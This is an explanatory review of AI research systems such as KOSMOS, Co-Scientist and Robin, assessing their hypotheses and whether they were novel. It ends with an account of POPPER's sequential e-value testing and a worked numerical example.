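KOSMOS's first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through the protein p53. In the data, the correlation was weakly negative, and 75.6% of random sets of five genes had a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but "unsupported" would be more accurate, because they had data on only four cell lines, and with so few, even a perfect correlation would occur by chance 8% of the time.

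KOSMOS also proposed that two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT did no better than many random genes. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response of one group of genes across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. Nusrat and Nusrat count the CDO1 result as the one success.

That success is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 39 in every 10,000 genes would do as well as CDO1, and a system that searched the dataset for strong correlations would almost certainly find one. Testing the gene again on the same data can't show whether KOSMOS found a real relationship or a chance correlation. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets. The obvious next step is to measure CDO1 in other cell lines.

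The third hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy. The genes ranked 248 patients by risk better than 98% of random sets of 12 genes did. But by another measure, the size of the difference in risk, 37% of random sets did at least as well. Nusrat and Nusrat call this result ambiguous. They suggest the genes may mostly reflect how fast the tumour cells divide, which many other sets of genes would also reflect.

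According to *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, independent scientists rated 79.4% of the statements in KOSMOS's reports as accurate. This is consistent with one clear success among three hypotheses, because a report can describe many facts correctly and still draw a wrong conclusion from them. Three hypotheses are also too few to estimate how often KOSMOS is right.

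### Were the findings new?

The best-known dispute concerns work by José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who had spent years studying cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic-resistance genes from one bacterial species to another. They had discovered that these elements get into new species by using tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Before publishing, they gave Co-Scientist the problem. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first matched their discovery.

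The team deliberately chose a test question whose answer they already knew. Penadés explained in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they needed a question they had already explored. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) write in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that this was because it can take decades to find out whether an AI-generated hypothesis is correct.

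Google DeepMind describes the result as unpublished and known only inside Penadés's laboratory. But ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a blog post that draws on reporting by New Scientist, points out that Co-Scientist had received a 2023 paper by the same team containing a version of the hypothesis. That paper had already reported that the elements steal phage tails. At the time, the team thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Co-Scientist therefore only had to extend the idea of stolen tails.

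Penadés accepted that everything the system needed had been published "in different bits" and credited the system with putting them together. This is almost exactly what Swanson meant by undiscovered public knowledge. In remarks quoted in *sparks of original thought*, an online forum discussion, Penadés also said that the other four explanations all made sense and that his team had never thought of one of them, which they were now investigating. If experiments support that hypothesis, it could be better evidence of originality than the famous match.

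According to the same blog post, the writer David Gerard objected that researchers had already studied Co-Scientist's liver fibrosis drugs for that disease. A blog post is a weak source for this, and the objection concerns only whether the idea was new, not whether the drugs worked. Still, the Co-Scientist paper calls the targets "novel", and Google DeepMind's account of the liver experiment does not discuss earlier studies of the drugs.

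Whether the leukaemia proposals were new depends on whether the drug, its target or the stage of use has to be new. Binimetinib had already been through a clinical trial for the disease, so only the proposal to use it at an earlier stage could be new. For KIRA6, Co-Scientist's own review noted that researchers had studied the drug's target in leukaemia but not the drug itself, and rated the novelty as moderate. That rating seems fair and is more informative than a yes or no. However, a figure caption in the paper calls KIRA6 "completely novel".

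Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping the cells behind the retina to engulf and clear away waste. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, its two hits were KL001 and ripasudil, a drug already used to treat glaucoma. The researchers confirmed ripasudil's effect in vitro. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible explanation. According to Nature Asia's press summary, the drug candidates had not previously been proposed for the disease, and Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both since overtaken by newer models.

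A 2023 review, *Suppressing Inflammation for the Treatment of Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, had already discussed ripasudil. It covers the drug's effects on inflammation and blood vessel growth, not on waste clearance, and abnormal vessels are a feature of the wet form of macular degeneration. The link between ripasudil and macular degeneration was therefore not new, but using the drug against the dry form through waste clearance may have been. A graph with a single node for macular degeneration would not distinguish the two forms.

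Some people on social media called Robin's idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White of FutureHouse replied that this was "great", because it meant people found the idea believable, and that what counts is whether it helps patients. His reply is a reasonable defence of the drug's value, but it doesn't settle whether the idea was new. The developers conceded that Robin's discovery was not a bold leap and needed further validation. *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, the published paper, makes a claim about automation in its title, and its abstract, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates".

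In a commentary on the Co-Scientist and Robin papers, summarised by Clinical Laboratory International, Elemento observes that the confirmed hypotheses largely recombine facts already in the literature. The details of these cases are consistent with that observation. Recombining known facts can produce useful ideas, as it did when Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease.

GPT-4 made a simpler novelty error when it suggested repeating an experiment. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues searched the cancer literature for its drug pairs and found none of them, although researchers had tested several of the single drugs on the same cells. But when the team gave GPT-4 the final results and asked what to test next, one of its three suggestions was celecoxib with quinacrine. The team had already tested that pair in the first round, where it scored below zero. A short script that checked suggestions against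 a list of past experiments would have caught the repeat.

### How POPPER tests a hypothesis on data

Many hypotheses have consequences that researchers can check in existing data, which is faster than running a new experiment. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that automates such checks. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics*, a review of AI agents in biology, lists this kind of sequential statistical testing among the ways to validate hypotheses.

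POPPER works in rounds:

1. A language-model agent works out something measurable that should be true if the hypothesis is true. If cadmium worsens diabetic retinopathy, for example, people with diabetes and high cadmium levels should have more retinopathy than similar people with low levels.
2. Another agent runs a statistical test on suitable data. The null hypothesis is that the predicted pattern does not exist, and the result is a p-value.
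3. The program converts the p-value into an e-value, a number that measures evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
4. If the product reaches a preset limit, the program accepts the hypothesis as supported. Otherwise the agents design another test, until they reach the maximum number of rounds.

The e-values are necessary because repeated testing produces false positives. If an agent runs five independent tests of a false hypothesis, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. An agent that kept testing until it found a significant result would eventually "confirm" almost any hypothesis.

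One standard way to convert a p-value *p* into an e-value is

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*).

If the null hypothesis is true, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average value of *e* is

∫₀¹ 1 ÷ (2√*p*) d*p* = 1.

The running product then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. So if the program accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 20, it will accept a false one at most 5% of the time, no matter how many tests it runs or when it stops. To keep the false-positive rate at or below α, the product must reach 1 ÷ α before the program accepts a hypothesis.

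Here is an invented example with four tests:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 40.3 |

The second test counts slightly against the hypothesis, and the product passes 20 only after the fourth. By the same formula, KOSMOS's result for CDO1, with a p-value of 0.0039, would have an e-value of about 8. Even if the data had not been reused, it would need support from another test.

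The guarantee holds only if each p-value is valid whatever the earlier tests found, which is not the case if an agent finds a pattern in the data and then tests it on the same data. The tests also have to be relevant. If high cadmium levels are common among smokers, smoking could explain a link between cadmium and retinopathy, and a very small p-value would not show that cadmium causes the damage. POPPER uses a language model to judge relevance, so it still depends on the kind of judgment that makes evaluators unreliable, though for a narrower question.

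In a hypothesis loop, POPPER could replace the plausibility score and the acceptance threshold wherever suitable data exist. Unlike a score of 75 from BioVerge's evaluator, a product of 20 has a known error rate if the conditions hold. POPPER can't replace the novelty check, because a well-known fact would easily pass its tests. A product that stays below the limit also doesn't show that a hypothesis is false, since the data may be too few or too noisy.

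POPPER limits the chance of accepting each false hypothesis, not the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are true, and POPPER accepts 60% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It accepts 60 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so 57% of the accepted hypotheses are true. That is far better than the original 10%, but a laboratory that tested every accepted hypothesis would still test 45 false ones. If the evidence threshold for acceptance were 100 instead of 20, at most nine false hypotheses would pass on average, but fewer true ones would pass too.
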